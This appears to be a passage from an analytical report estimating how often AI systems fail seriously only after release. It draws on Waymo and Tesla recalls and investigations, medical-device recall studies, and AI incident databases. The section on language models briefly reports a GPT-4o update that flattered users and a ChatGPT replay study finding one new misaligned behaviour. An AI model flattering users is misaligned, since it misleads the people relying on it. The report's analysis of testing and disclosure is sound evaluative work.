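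On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists only this event but covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. The fleet had driven more than 220 million miles by then, but driving on dry roads doesn't test how a car handles a flood. The filing includes no information on whether Waymo had tested this situation. Repeated runs towards a flooded stretch of test track could have shown whether the car would stop.

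Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars driving past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April, and seven entering freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. These 13 incidents happened on three days, so they were probably not independent. The filing gives no freeway mileage, so a rate per mile cannot be calculated from it.

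Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. Roadworks are common and easy to build on a test track, so testing could have found at least some versions of this fault. But roadworks come in many layouts, and Waymo's first fix did not handle all of them.

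Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that on 20 November Waymo announced a new recall over closed lanes and another over cars failing to obey people directing traffic by hand. Each recall apparently covers all 4,488 cars in the fleet. A test with a person giving police hand signals could probably have found the second fault, which Waymo had already fixed.

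An investigation doesn't necessarily mean that the software was at fault. NHTSA opened one in January 2026 after a Waymo car hit and injured a child. The opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), doesn't establish whether the car could have avoided the collision.

It is also easier to propose a test after a failure than before one. Once a car has dragged a pedestrian, simulating someone lying in front of it seems an obvious precaution. Engineers planning the tests would have had thousands of other plausible situations to consider, and the filings don't show how many of those they tested successfully.

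### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, requires a human driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. A failure can therefore involve the software, the driver or the software's warning to the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD system did not detect that its cameras had poor visibility, or did not warn the driver until just before the crash. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

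NHTSA estimates that 2.4 million vehicles had the system, but it doesn't report how many miles they were driven with the system on or what Tesla's tests had found. Glare is common, so if the system often failed to detect it, tests at sunrise and sunset should have revealed the problem. A fault that appeared only in an unusual combination of light, dust and traffic would have been much harder to find.

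In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, into 58 incidents in which Tesla cars using FSD had reportedly broken traffic laws, for example by running red lights. The incidents included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Testers can easily check whether a car stops at a red light, but they can still miss a rare failure to stop. If the 2.9 million cars covered by the investigation had each driven 1,000 miles with the system on, 58 incidents would be one per 50 million miles. The true rate is probably much higher, because drivers don't report every red light their car runs.

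### Language models

For language models, the evidence is mainly what developers have chosen to disclose. The nearest thing to a count comes from OpenAI's replay study, whose researchers knew of only one significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT across four releases. That is a rate of 25%, but with so few releases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 81%. The behaviour, opening a web browser to do arithmetic, was also far less serious than a vehicle dragging a pedestrian.

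Other disclosures don't allow even this rough calculation. OpenAI explained how it came to release the GPT-4o update that flattered users, and Anthropic described the faults in Claude's servers and Claude Code. Neither company published a list of all its other updates and the faults that appeared in each, so nobody can work out what share of updates went wrong.

Practical tests could have caught some of these failures. A test for sycophancy would probably have flagged the GPT-4o update, and engineers could have found Claude Code's memory error by resuming a session that had been idle for an hour. The misdirected requests on Claude's servers were harder to catch because there were few of them at first.

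Two public databases cover incidents involving many developers' AI systems. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news stories, which its editors group into incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that finds incidents by searching news articles automatically. The number of recorded incidents is rising in both, but neither tracks how many AI systems are in use or how often people use them.

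We can't infer a rising failure rate from a rising incident count without knowing how much AI is used. If a database lists 200 incidents one year and 400 the next, while the use of AI grows fourfold, the number of incidents per use has halved. The count may also rise because journalists take more interest in AI, or because the database's editors broaden their definition of an incident.

Many entries in AI incident databases describe deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a faked voice to steal money. The voice generator may have worked as its developer intended, so the incident doesn't show that testing missed a malfunction. The databases also rarely include what the developer's tests had found, so even a complete list of incidents would not show how many of them testing had missed.

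### Why the recorded failures are a biased sample

Recalls include many minor faults. Waymo filed its recall over gates and chains to meet its reporting duties, months after fixing the software. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by how dangerous they are, but neither of the two medical studies reports how many recalls fell into each class. Some recalls also had nothing to do with AI, including 14 for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical hazards in Lee and colleagues' count.

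Other failures are never recorded. Lee and colleagues did not count software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the regulator thinks this may have led to under-reporting. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports additional deaths found in heavily redacted federal records. Those records show that a driver-assistance system was on, but they don't prove that it caused the crashes.

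Failures that developers catch before release are even harder to count. Suppose a company discovers ten serious faults in a product after launch. Testing missed 1% of the known faults if it had already caught 990, but half of them if it had caught only ten. Companies seldom publish how many they catch, and Abulibdeh and colleagues note that negative or inconclusive findings about medical AI are rarely published.

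Wider use also produces more recorded failures. Waymo reportedly plans to expand its fleet about fivefold, to 20,000 cars, so its count of incidents could rise steeply even if the cars drive as safely as they do now. Differences in use can also distort comparisons between companies. In Lee and colleagues' study, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. But they did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device, and more people have the chance to notice a fault in a popular device.

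Counting minor recalls makes serious failures look more common than they are, while unreported faults make them look rarer, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### What share of systems the evidence supports

The evidence suggests that manufacturers recall about 3% of AI medical devices within a year of clearance and 8% within five years, for any reason. In Ren and colleagues' data, 2.1% of software-only products had been recalled, but many had been on sale for only a short time. These figures don't show what share of devices had serious failures that testing missed. If 10% to 90% of recalls were for such failures, the five-year share would be about 0.8% to 7%, excluding serious failures that never led to a recall.

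There are too few driverless taxi services to calculate a meaningful percentage. Cruise filed three recalls between April 2023 and August 2024. The last, described in Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), covered 1,194 vehicles. Waymo filed or announced at least six between May 2025 and November 2026. Both companies had faults to correct after release, but two companies are weak evidence about the next one. Counting recalled vehicles doesn't help, because cars in a fleet share software and a single fault can lead to the recall of all of them.

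Counting software releases would be better, since a new release can introduce a fault that the previous one lacked, as happened with the school buses. Waymo could publish how many releases it has made and how many it later had to correct. Language-model developers could publish the same counts for model updates, and list which serious faults they found before each release and which in the six months after. Until they do, there is no defensible figure for the share of language models that fail seriously only after release.
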